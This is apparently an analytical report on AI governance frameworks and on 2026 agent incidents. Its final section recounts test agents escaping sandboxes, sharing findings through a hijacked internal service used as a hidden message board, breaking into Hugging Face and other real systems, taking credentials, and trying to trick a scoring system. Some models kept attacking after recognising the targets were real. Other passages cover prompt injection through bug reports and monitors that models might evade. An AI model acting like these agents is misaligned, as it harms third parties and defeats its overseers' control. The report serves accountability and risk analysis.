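Lawmakers had considered stronger proposals that included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Even the narrower bill divided the industry. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among its opponents.

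Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much of the California law. New York gives developers less time to report an incident, allows higher penalties for repeat violations and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

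| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations | Developers with a model above 10^26 calculations and revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Main documents | Framework and model reports for the AI Office; public summaries where needed | Public framework and model reports; confidential summaries on internal use | Public framework |
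| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who may check | The AI Office or experts it appoints, with access to the model | The state receives reports, but no agency gets a special power to test models | The new office oversees developers and receives reports |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

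A $1 million fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, so the state laws depend more on publicity than on fines. Under these laws, a false statement about safety is illegal as well as embarrassing, and employees who know it is false have some protection if they report it.

Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits of developers starting in 2028, a check that California left out. An auditor could discover that a company wasn't following its published framework, which California's Attorney General might learn only from a whistleblower or after an incident. But an audit against the company's own framework would reveal little about whether the framework was any good.

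### Deploying an agent in the EU

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. An organisation's duties depend on what it uses the agent for. The travel assistant's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, under transparency rules that have applied since August 2026. Booking flights isn't a high-risk use. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants, deciding who gets a loan, and many uses in education, public benefits, policing and critical infrastructure.

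An organisation that deploys an agent in a high-risk use will have to:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary training and authority
- monitor the system, and stop using it and alert the provider if it appears to pose a serious risk
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell employees before using the system at work, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them

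Public bodies, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, must also assess beforehand how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. A deployer that breaks the rules can face the same maximum fine as a developer.

A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. Suppose a company buys a general office agent and tells it to rank job applicants, a use the vendor never intended. The company has changed the agent's purpose to a high-risk one, so it takes on the provider's duties, such as documenting the system and showing that it meets the Act's requirements. This is easy to do by accident with agents, because changing the purpose may take only a sentence in the instructions.

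None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, an amendment to the Act postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until 2 December 2027, a company that uses an agent to reject job applicants in Paris must still obey data protection and employment law, but not the Act's rules on oversight and logs.

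### The White House accord

The United States has no equivalent federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
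2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

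Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord's main gap is that it doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls, agree to examine only some of them, and then issue a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who can audit. Her criticism is still correct, because a company could keep the promise with either a months-long examination of its training runs or a short review of its paperwork.

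A California bill, AB 1405, proposed a partial remedy. AI auditors would enrol in a public registry with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. This would make it easier to find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has reported misconduct, but not whether the auditor could detect a model that behaves differently when it is being tested.

On 3 December, the administration and the companies agreed on dates. The companies are to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House said the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January as well. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls these official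 deadlines for a nonbinding accord, and a company that misses one faces no fine.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider whose access to a company's models, staff and records is similar to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. By then the company may have used it internally for months, and some of the worst risks could arise during that time. Testing the model also can't show whether the company's monitors cover every use or how staff respond to a warning, and the model may recognise that it is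 being tested. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluation work itself, but its argument fits the Hugging Face breach, which happened during development.

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. The METR team has six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a leading AI company. They could easily spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. They can still find serious problems, but their findings won't show that the parts they had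 no time to examine are safe.

Accenture raises a different problem because Anthropic pays for its work and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic to survive, but a harsh report could damage a valuable partnership.

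OpenAI moved later and promised less access, signing agreements on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce for a first phase of assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners and thinks the agreements may well satisfy the White House accord, but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

There was also a dispute about whether OpenAI's staff could talk freely to evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even an evaluator who can read every document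 will miss a lot if employees won't explain what the documents leave out.

By early December 2026, one company had given outsiders close to an employee's level of access, and another had signed contracts for more limited access. METR had published its study of Anthropic's research, without the evidence that Anthropic removed. The accord's first deadlines were still weeks away. None of these arrangements lets an evaluator stop a release, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

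### Guidance or duties?

The best argument for voluntary guidance is that governments can write and correct it quickly. IMDA revised the Model Framework within four months of launching it. The EU adopted its Act in 2024 and has already had to amend it to postpone rules that weren't ready to apply. A legislature writing detailed AI rules in 2022 would probably have had chatbots in mind and might have said nothing useful about an agent's permissions.

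Guidance can also be a trial run for regulation. MDDI told Parliament in July that guidelines for particular sectors, such as finance and healthcare, give regulators useful feedback for future policy. Regulators can learn from a bank's experience that a control is unworkable before they make it compulsory everywhere.

But guidance has the most effect on organisations that were already inclined to be careful. The people an agent harms often did not choose to use it, like the restaurant whose reservation system went down, so a deployer may save money through carelessness that harms others. Lawsuits correct this only if victims can find out what happened and afford to prove it. A developer can also withdraw a voluntary promise just when keeping it becomes expensive. Critics quoted by CNBC compare the present arrangement to relying on the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

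Desai warns that audits could become too expensive for smaller developers, which is a good reason for California's revenue threshold. But that threshold would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, so revenue is a poor measure of risk.

The argument about speed applies mainly to technical controls. Advice on blocking prompt injection may be out of date in a year, so it makes sense to leave it to guidance. A legal duty to report serious incidents, keep logs or admit inspectors would have been as useful in 2023 as it is now, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing the best safeguard. The EU's rules for developers come closest to this division between guidance and law. Singapore could do something similar for deployers without writing a full AI law. Its data protection law already requires organisations to report serious data breaches, and a similar duty could cover agent incidents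 that may do as much harm without leaking anything, such as deleting a hospital's appointments or sending a large payment to the wrong person.

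## Where do government and developer frameworks overlap, and where do they diverge?

Under both kinds of framework, an organisation identifies risks, decides which are serious, adds safeguards and judges what risk remains. The steps and vocabulary are similar, but the risks assessed can be very different. A deployer using a government framework might spend a week assessing whether an agent could refund the wrong customer, a mistake far too small for any developer's framework, without considering whether the model could break into a bank.

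| | ARC Framework | Model Framework | Developers' safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | The agentic system | The agentic system, its suppliers and the people who work with it | Mainly the model |
| Meaning of "capability" | An action the system can carry out with its tools | Another name for action-space | A model's ability to cause severe harm or help someone cause it |
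| Harms that count | Nine hazards, from lost data to weapons | Five types, from erroneous actions to disrupted systems | Catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons |
| Likelihood | A score from 1 to 5 | Factors that raise or lower it, with no score | Mostly absent from the thresholds, but relevant to judging safeguards |
| Who sets the threshold | The organisation's governance team | Nobody; the organisation uses its judgement | The developer |
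| When | Before deployment, while the team builds the system | Before deployment, and again if monitoring reveals a problem | During training, before release and during some internal use |
| Result of crossing the threshold | Controls for that risk in that system | No fixed result; the organisation may limit the agent further or pick another task | Stronger safeguards for the model, and sometimes a delay |
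| Who accepts the residual risk | The deploying organisation | The deploying organisation | The developer's executives |

### Likelihood and scale

Developers have a good reason to treat likelihood differently from governments. Their capability thresholds describe what a model could do, regardless of how likely anyone is to make it do so. Suppose one user in a million wants to build a weapon. A model with 100 million users has 100 such people, so its developer can assume someone will try and focus on whether the model would help. A company with one agent and 40 employees can't assume that anyone will attack it this year, so it needs to estimate how likely an attack is.

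Developers do use likelihood for more ordinary risks. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's Preparedness Framework thresholds and a second method, its enterprise risk framework. Staff using the second method rate compliance, security, reputational and operational risks by likelihood and impact, then class each risk as acceptable, in need of mitigation or unacceptable. This is close to what GovTech does. OpenAI also makes IMDA's point about context, writing that "what is acceptable in one product setting may be high-risk in another". So the choice of method depends more on the kind of risk than on whether a government or a company wrote the framework.

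The two senses of "capability" are harder to reconcile. Khoo and colleagues use "capabilities" for the actions an agent can take given its components and design. They call those components and design "affordances", a term from design research for what an environment makes possible. Developers measure how well the model performs the actions, which neither term covers.

In both cases, the organisation that hopes to profit from the system decides how much risk to accept, and the people who might be harmed have no say. A developer's mistake affects more people because every customer inherits it. If OpenAI decides that a model's safeguards are good enough, thousands of deployers build on that decision, usually without knowing how close it was.

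### Real overlap

Both kinds of framework cover weapons, but only developers do much about them. Khoo and colleagues put weapons in the same hazard category as fraud, scams and smuggling, and their register has no control specifically for weapons. Developers test their models for this danger and screen conversations for it. The deployer's best protection is to choose a model whose developer does both well.

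The frameworks match more closely in their use of layered safeguards. GovTech combines a structured search interface with a filter for hidden commands, and Anthropic combines classifiers with payments to people who find ways past them. Both assume that any single safeguard will sometimes fail. Both kinds of framework also rely on monitoring, but a deployer monitors its own agents, while a developer monitors for abuse across all its customers.

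Developer and government frameworks limit access in different ways. OpenAI limited who could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, allowing only a small group of testers, while a deployer that removes an agent's payment tool limits what the agent can reach. An organisation may need both kinds of limit, because a trusted employee can still give an agent too many permissions.

Government and developer frameworks overlap most inside AI companies, where the developer is also a deployer. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on a model's access, which is also among IMDA's risk factors.

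### One coding agent, two assessments

A hypothetical company makes appointment software for clinics. Its coding agent reads bug reports, including those patients submit through a web form. It looks up documentation online, writes a fix, tests it in an isolated environment and uploads it for an engineer to approve. The model's developer uses OpenAI's definitions and rates the model High for cyber capability, which means it is skilled at hacking.

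The company starts with the ARC Framework. The agent has six of the thirteen capabilities: planning, choosing among tools, internet access, other programmatic interfaces, running code, and managing files and data. The company uses GovTech's sample threshold for a moderate organisation, which is 3 for both impact and likelihood. Its assessors might score three of the risks like this:

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Relevant? |
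|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden command in a web page hijacks the agent | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| The agent deletes files or database tables | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| The agent gains permissions that nobody gave it | 4 | 2 | No |

The assessment has already been useful because it leads the company to filter what the agent reads, keep recoverable copies of its files and require approval for destructive changes. An alert assessor would also notice that a patient's bug report can contain a hidden command as easily as a web page can.

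But the last likelihood score is probably wrong. On GovTech's scale, a 2 can mean that the failure needs a more capable attacker, which would be fair for an average model in an isolated environment. A model rated High, though, may itself be that attacker, and one malicious bug report could prompt it to attack. A score of 3 is easier to defend, and it would make the risk relevant, so the company would have to adopt controls for it. The register has no entry for a model that is too skilled, so nothing in it would prompt the assessors to raise the score.

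The rating also affects how much the company can trust its controls. An environment that reliably contains ordinary software may not contain a model that can find an unknown flaw in the environment. If the assessors assume the isolation is fully effective, they will underestimate the residual risk as well.

The developer's assessment begins months earlier. Its testers give the model hacking tasks and the tools that help it perform best, and conclude that it has reached the High level. The developer then trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds filters and monitors, and restricts suspicious accounts. Some of these safeguards also protect the clinics. For example, if a hidden command told the agent to attack another company, the developer's monitor might stop it.

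However, the developer doesn't know that strangers write some of the bug reports, that the agent's password also opens the live appointments database, or that one engineer has to approve 60 changes a day. A change that wipes out next month's appointments requires no hacking skill, so a cyber safeguard would probably let it through. The harm would be serious for patients but far less severe than anything the developer's framework covers.

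Switching to another developer could make the company's assessment harder. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so an equally skilled Claude model would not be rated High under it. Assessors might mistake the missing rating for a sign of lower risk. They would have to check the model's system card instead, or the separate framework Anthropic uses to comply with California's SB 53. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes that framework, which has its own tiers for evaluating models.

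### What the deployer needs from the developer

To finish its assessment, the clinic software company would need answers to several questions that only the developer can answer well:

- How skilled is the model at hacking, and did the developer measure this or assign the rating as a precaution?
- Which safeguards apply to the version the company is buying? Testers may have switched some off, and the programming interface may not have the same ones as the chat product.
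- How often do hidden commands succeed when the model has tools like these?
- How often does it use forbidden methods to finish a task?
- What happens when a monitor flags an action? A coding agent that stops halfway through changing a database could leave it in a worse state than before.
- Will the developer warn customers before it changes the model, and tell them if it later discovers a new danger?

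The figures should come from tests of agents. Khoo and colleagues cite three studies that found agents more prone to unsafe behaviour than their underlying models. A model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests in conversation may refuse fewer once it has a browser and a list of steps to complete.

Some of these answers will be in the system card, but the ARC Framework doesn't require teams to read it, which is too lax for any agent that can run code. Among outside sources, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) provides six categories of information, including evaluation and safety, on 30 widely used agentic products. It is more useful to a company buying one of those products than to one building its own agent.

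Public information may also be getting harder to find. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which examines 13 organisations, found uneven progress in documenting how their models affect people. It warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private channels. A confidential report may be very useful to a regulator, but a company choosing a coding agent will not see it.

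### Developers' own advice on agents

Developers also publish separate advice on building and securing agents, which is much closer to the government documents than their safety frameworks are. According to Khoo and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* recommends limiting the actions an agent can take and making sure that people can trace those actions to someone responsible. Google's introduction to its approach for secure agents has three principles: an agent should have a human controller, limited powers, and plans and actions that people can observe. IMDA gives deployers much the same advice.

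Google also combines fixed security rules with defences that use a model's reasoning to recognise an attack, and IMDA recommends a similar mix. It is encouraging that a developer and a government agency reached similar answers, but this doesn't prove that the controls work, because both may be drawing on the same older ideas from computer security.

Khoo and colleagues consider this guidance either too narrow or too general for an organisation to put into practice. They had a reason to stress its faults because they were introducing an alternative, but their criticism is partly fair. Although "limited powers" is a good principle, the clinic software company can't use it to decide whether its agent may open the appointments database. With the ARC Framework, the assessors can at least identify a particular risk and a list of controls.

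The agent guidance can help a customer build a safer agent, but it also has no equivalent of a capability threshold to tell a developer when to hold a model back. A deployer who reads only this guidance may therefore never learn how dangerous the model is, while reading only the developer's safety framework will lead them to underestimate how much the company knows about securing agents.

The most promising link between government and developer frameworks comes from research on AI control, which studies how to limit the damage from a model that may be working against its operators. According to Khoo and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute advocates control levels that depend on what a model can do in a particular kind of attack. Under such a scheme, the coding agent's High rating would automatically require stronger isolation than a weaker model needs. Deployers could then use a developer's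 test results without interpreting them from scratch.

### The Berkeley profile

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have tried to cover both kinds of framework in one document, the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, which the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published in February 2026. A profile adapts a general standard to a particular technology. This one extends NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which organisations of any kind can use, to agents. The centre had already published an *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (2025) for general-purpose models.

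The new profile combines risks that other frameworks treat separately. According to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), it covers agents that undermine human oversight, copy themselves, collude, or spread false information from one to the next. Self-replication also appears in developers' frameworks, while collusion and spreading errors are closer to IMDA's concerns. An organisation using the profile would have to consider all these risks for the same system.

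Under NIST's framework, organisations should also document risks that nobody can measure, as the vendor Speeki's *Measuring agentic AI risk* explains. OpenAI, by contrast, sets thresholds only for dangers it considers measurable. Recording that nobody knows how to test for collusion, for example, isn't much protection, but it stops readers from taking a missing score as a sign of safety.

The main dispute is over whether the profile escapes the limits of frameworks designed for models. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports the profile's claim that traditional model-centred approaches can't deal adequately with agents. Stanford Law School's article argues that the profile still relies on such an approach, and that the profile's controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address", because a shutdown rule offers no protection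 if the agent can rewrite it.

This objection is serious for controls that the agent can edit, but much less so for those that outside systems enforce, such as a bank's payment limit. However, which controls an agent can reach depends partly on its hacking skill, so the clinic software company needs the developer's test results to know which of its controls are safely out of reach.

### What 31 organisations told the OECD

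Few organisations seem to assess agents as whole systems. The best recent figures come from the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD runs the process's voluntary reporting framework and launched version 2.0 in May, with new questions on agents and a simpler form for small companies (OECD, 2026). The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* says 31 organisations reported between June and September.

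OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, analyses what they wrote about agents:

| Finding | Organisations | Share of those with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a report | 31 | |
| Build or deploy agents | 26 | 100% |
| Report specific practices for identifying risks from agents' capabilities | 20 | 77% |
| Describe how they cover agents when managing risk across the system's life | 16 | 62% |
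| Describe assessing the whole system | 8 | 31% |

The eight organisations in the last row consider the agent's tools, data, memory, connections and surroundings as well as its model. A small staff can do this. One organisation with fewer than ten employees checks which connectors and tools each AI product can reach and "what it could do without human action", which is a short version of the ARC Framework's central question.

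The form may exaggerate the gap between 20 and 8. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has a checkbox for practices that identify agents' risks, and the 20 may have done little more than tick it. The figure of 8 depends on what organisations chose to describe. Some may assess whole systems without mentioning it, and others may describe an assessment they carry out badly.

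The sample also makes it hard to generalise. The OECD's list of the 31 includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but also a Korean preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro. More than 50 organisations had pledged to report, but two of them, Amazon and Mistral AI, had no 2026 report listed by late November. All 31 volunteered, and organisations that volunteer to describe their safety practices are probably more careful than average, so the true share that assesses whole systems may well be lower than 31%.

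### The limits of self-reporting

The OECD doesn't check whether these reports are true. Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They can remove an organisation if its report proves inaccurate or if it doesn't act as the report describes, but someone else would usually have to discover the problem.

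The reports that developers filed in 2025, under the first version, show that a complete report can contain little information. Most answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) direct readers to a section of its website. The information there may be good, but Anthropic can change those pages later, so the report is a poor record of what the company was doing at the time. Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) lists Anthropic's report at 10 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. The report from KYP.ai, a medium-sized German company, was 27 pages.

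Length is a crude measure, and a short report can be more honest than a long one, but reports this different are hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributes some of the variation to the form's lack of structure. The tick boxes in version 2.0 make comparison easier, but they also make it easier to claim a practice without explaining it.

Self-reporting also can't reveal what a company hasn't noticed. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated one of the risks from its models as very low. It later found that it had overlooked the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers, which were running without its bioweapon filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its assessment to low and said other unknown gaps of this kind were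 now more likely, though it thought the missing filters were very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. This is the kind of mistake a deployer makes, because Anthropic had tested the model and built the filters but hadn't checked every place where people were using the model.

Yet outsiders know about the error largely because Anthropic published it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz says he was sceptical of such reports but came to value them, provided the company isn't leaving out the worst, because this one disclosed alarming problems that Anthropic had no obligation to reveal. By contrast, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards only after Reuters had reported on one of the sites, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Voluntary reports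 are useful, but the fact that an organisation hasn't reported a problem is very weak evidence that it has none.

### A sensible division of work, or a gap?

There is a good case that the two kinds of framework divide the work correctly. A developer can hire experts in hacking and biology and test a model once for all its customers, but it can't inspect thousands of offices to see who approves the agent's changes. Deployers know their own offices but could never run the developer's tests. The OECD's reporting form reflects this view by letting organisations choose between thresholds for capability and thresholds for the severity of harm, depending on their role.

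Medicine has a similar division. A manufacturer tests a drug, and a doctor decides whether it suits a patient who already takes others. This works because the manufacturer has to tell the doctor about side effects and dangerous combinations. In AI, the deployer gets a system card that may not contain the information it needs, and Singapore's framework doesn't require the deployer to read it. The argument that the division is sensible therefore depends on how well information flows between developers and deployers, and at present it flows poorly.

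Even with better information, some harms would still fall outside both kinds of framework because they combine a skilled model with a modest loss, as in the gym waitlist case. GovTech could cover many such cases by adding one entry to its register, for a model whose skill exceeds what the system's controls can contain. The matching control, which should be at Level 0, would be to get the developer's test results before giving the agent permission to run code.

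Risks that are small for each deployer but large in total are harder to deal with. Suppose 10,000 companies run coding agents on the same model, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year that its agent breaks into something it shouldn't. Each company can reasonably consider this rare and set it aside. Together they should expect about ten break-ins a year, and perhaps many more in a bad year, because one hidden command might work on all the agents. The developer is best placed to see the pattern, but ten moderate break-ins wouldn't reach its thresholds. Neither kind of framework makes anyone responsible for adding up the risk, so the total could be unacceptable even if every deployer's assessment is sound.

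## How well did the frameworks fit the agent incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems. The companies were still training or testing the models, and the agents were not acting on a customer's request. The cases are a hard test for both kinds of framework, because Singapore's frameworks cover deployment and the developers' mostly cover release.

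### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents also had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use, because OpenAI wanted to measure everything the models could do. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the incident that followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol for a smaller part.

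Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on those 198 began looking for help. They turned an internal software service into a message board to share discoveries between separate sandboxes. Some then reached the internet and looked for answers at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July these agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

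Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board. The agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting it. OpenAI adds that many agents already had the right answers but thought the software would check how they had got them. The software did not check this, so the break-in gained those agents nothing.

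Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and informed Hugging Face that day.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that someone or something had taken control of the internal service. They rebuilt it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

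The outside investigation doesn't cover these warnings. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Outsiders therefore depend on OpenAI's account of the weeks when it could most easily have prevented the breach.

### Anthropic's models and three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases happened in April.

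The tests used environments run by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the access was open. Each of the three models reacted differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it continued anyway.
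- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that the internet was simulated.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

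Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes the open internet connection, but it fits Opus 4.7's behavior less well, because the model kept attacking after it had worked out where it was. Anthropic also notes that the newest model behaved best, but warns that three isolated incidents are too few to establish a trend.

### The Medicare portal

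On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model opened non-public statistics on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). OpenAI says the model accessed no personal health records.

The delay in disclosing the breach did more damage than the access itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learnt of the breach in August but didn't notify the government until 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach occurred, when it emailed a publicly available address. The government may have been slow too, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra.

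| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three organisations | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | From April | 18 June |
| Developer found out | 20 July | 24 July | August |
| Developer notified the victim | 20 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July by Anthropic | Late September by Australia's prime minister |

### Would Singapore's factors have flagged the risk?

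The hacking tests would have scored high on some of IMDA's risk factors and low on others. The agents had a lot of autonomy, difficult tasks and the ability to run code, all of which raise the risk. But on paper they had no external access and no sensitive data, and staff could delete a sandbox if something went wrong. IMDA gives no rule for combining the factors, so a reasonable assessor could have called the tests low-risk. Anthropic admits that a test range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk".

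The entry for external access was wrong in both cases. At Anthropic, someone needed to check whether the test machines could reach the internet. IMDA's factor for outside providers would have been a good reason to check, since another company ran the environment.

OpenAI's mistake was harder to spot. Its sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach an internal service that did. Taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through a system, could have revealed this route if the assessors had also traced where the agents' own output could go. They would then have had to judge whether the agents were skilled enough to use it, but IMDA's factors don't include the model's skill. It would also help to ask what an agent could reach if its isolation failed.

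IMDA's advice on identity fits the Hugging Face case only partly. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes shared one login to the internal service, so giving each agent its own identity would have been an improvement. But OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads after the outage in early July, and the agents still got out a few days later.

IMDA's advice to stop an agent after a serious alert fits much better. If OpenAI had followed it on 27 June and classed the alert as serious, the test would have stopped two weeks before the breach. It is unclear whether the agents would have tried again later.

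IMDA's list of harms includes unauthorised actions, which exactly describes the breach in the Medicare case. The ARC Framework fits the case less well. One of its worked examples, Researcher, resembles a health research agent, and the appendix marks nine risks as relevant to it. None of the nine is that the agent will enter a part of a website where it isn't allowed. The two risks about websites concern what a site could do to the agent.

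### Did the developers' frameworks cover testing?

OpenAI's rules probably didn't cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. The company's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, but OpenAI first said in August that it couldn't rule out that level, and that was about a different model, Astra. Its Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally "and in some cases internally", where the risk comes from getting around oversight. The agents did get around oversight, but the model was never intended for release, and it was under test rather than in use by staff.

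GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer case, because OpenAI also sold it to customers. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around the commercial version can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Evidence that the product was safe therefore provided little information about how the same model would behave in a test without those protections.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy focuses more on models inside the company, but it has no cyber threshold, and its threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on access to sensitive assets. The valuable assets in these incidents belonged to third parties, and the test machines were separate from Anthropic's sensitive systems and customer data, so an assessor looking for such access would have found none.

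Tests like these are worth running, but a framework that requires them should also set rules for containing the model while some of its safeguards are off.

### Missing rules and broken rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both already had a rule that models in these tests should stay off the internet. Anthropic and Irregular failed to put the rule into practice, which better documentation might have fixed. OpenAI did enforce it, but its agents got around the barriers, so OpenAI needed stronger ones and a way to detect when one had failed.

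Other rules were missing. OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning in much of their training and in most internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the breach. It also had no settled rule for notifying victims. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that staff had seen the Medicare breach as "a technical situation" and had tried to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

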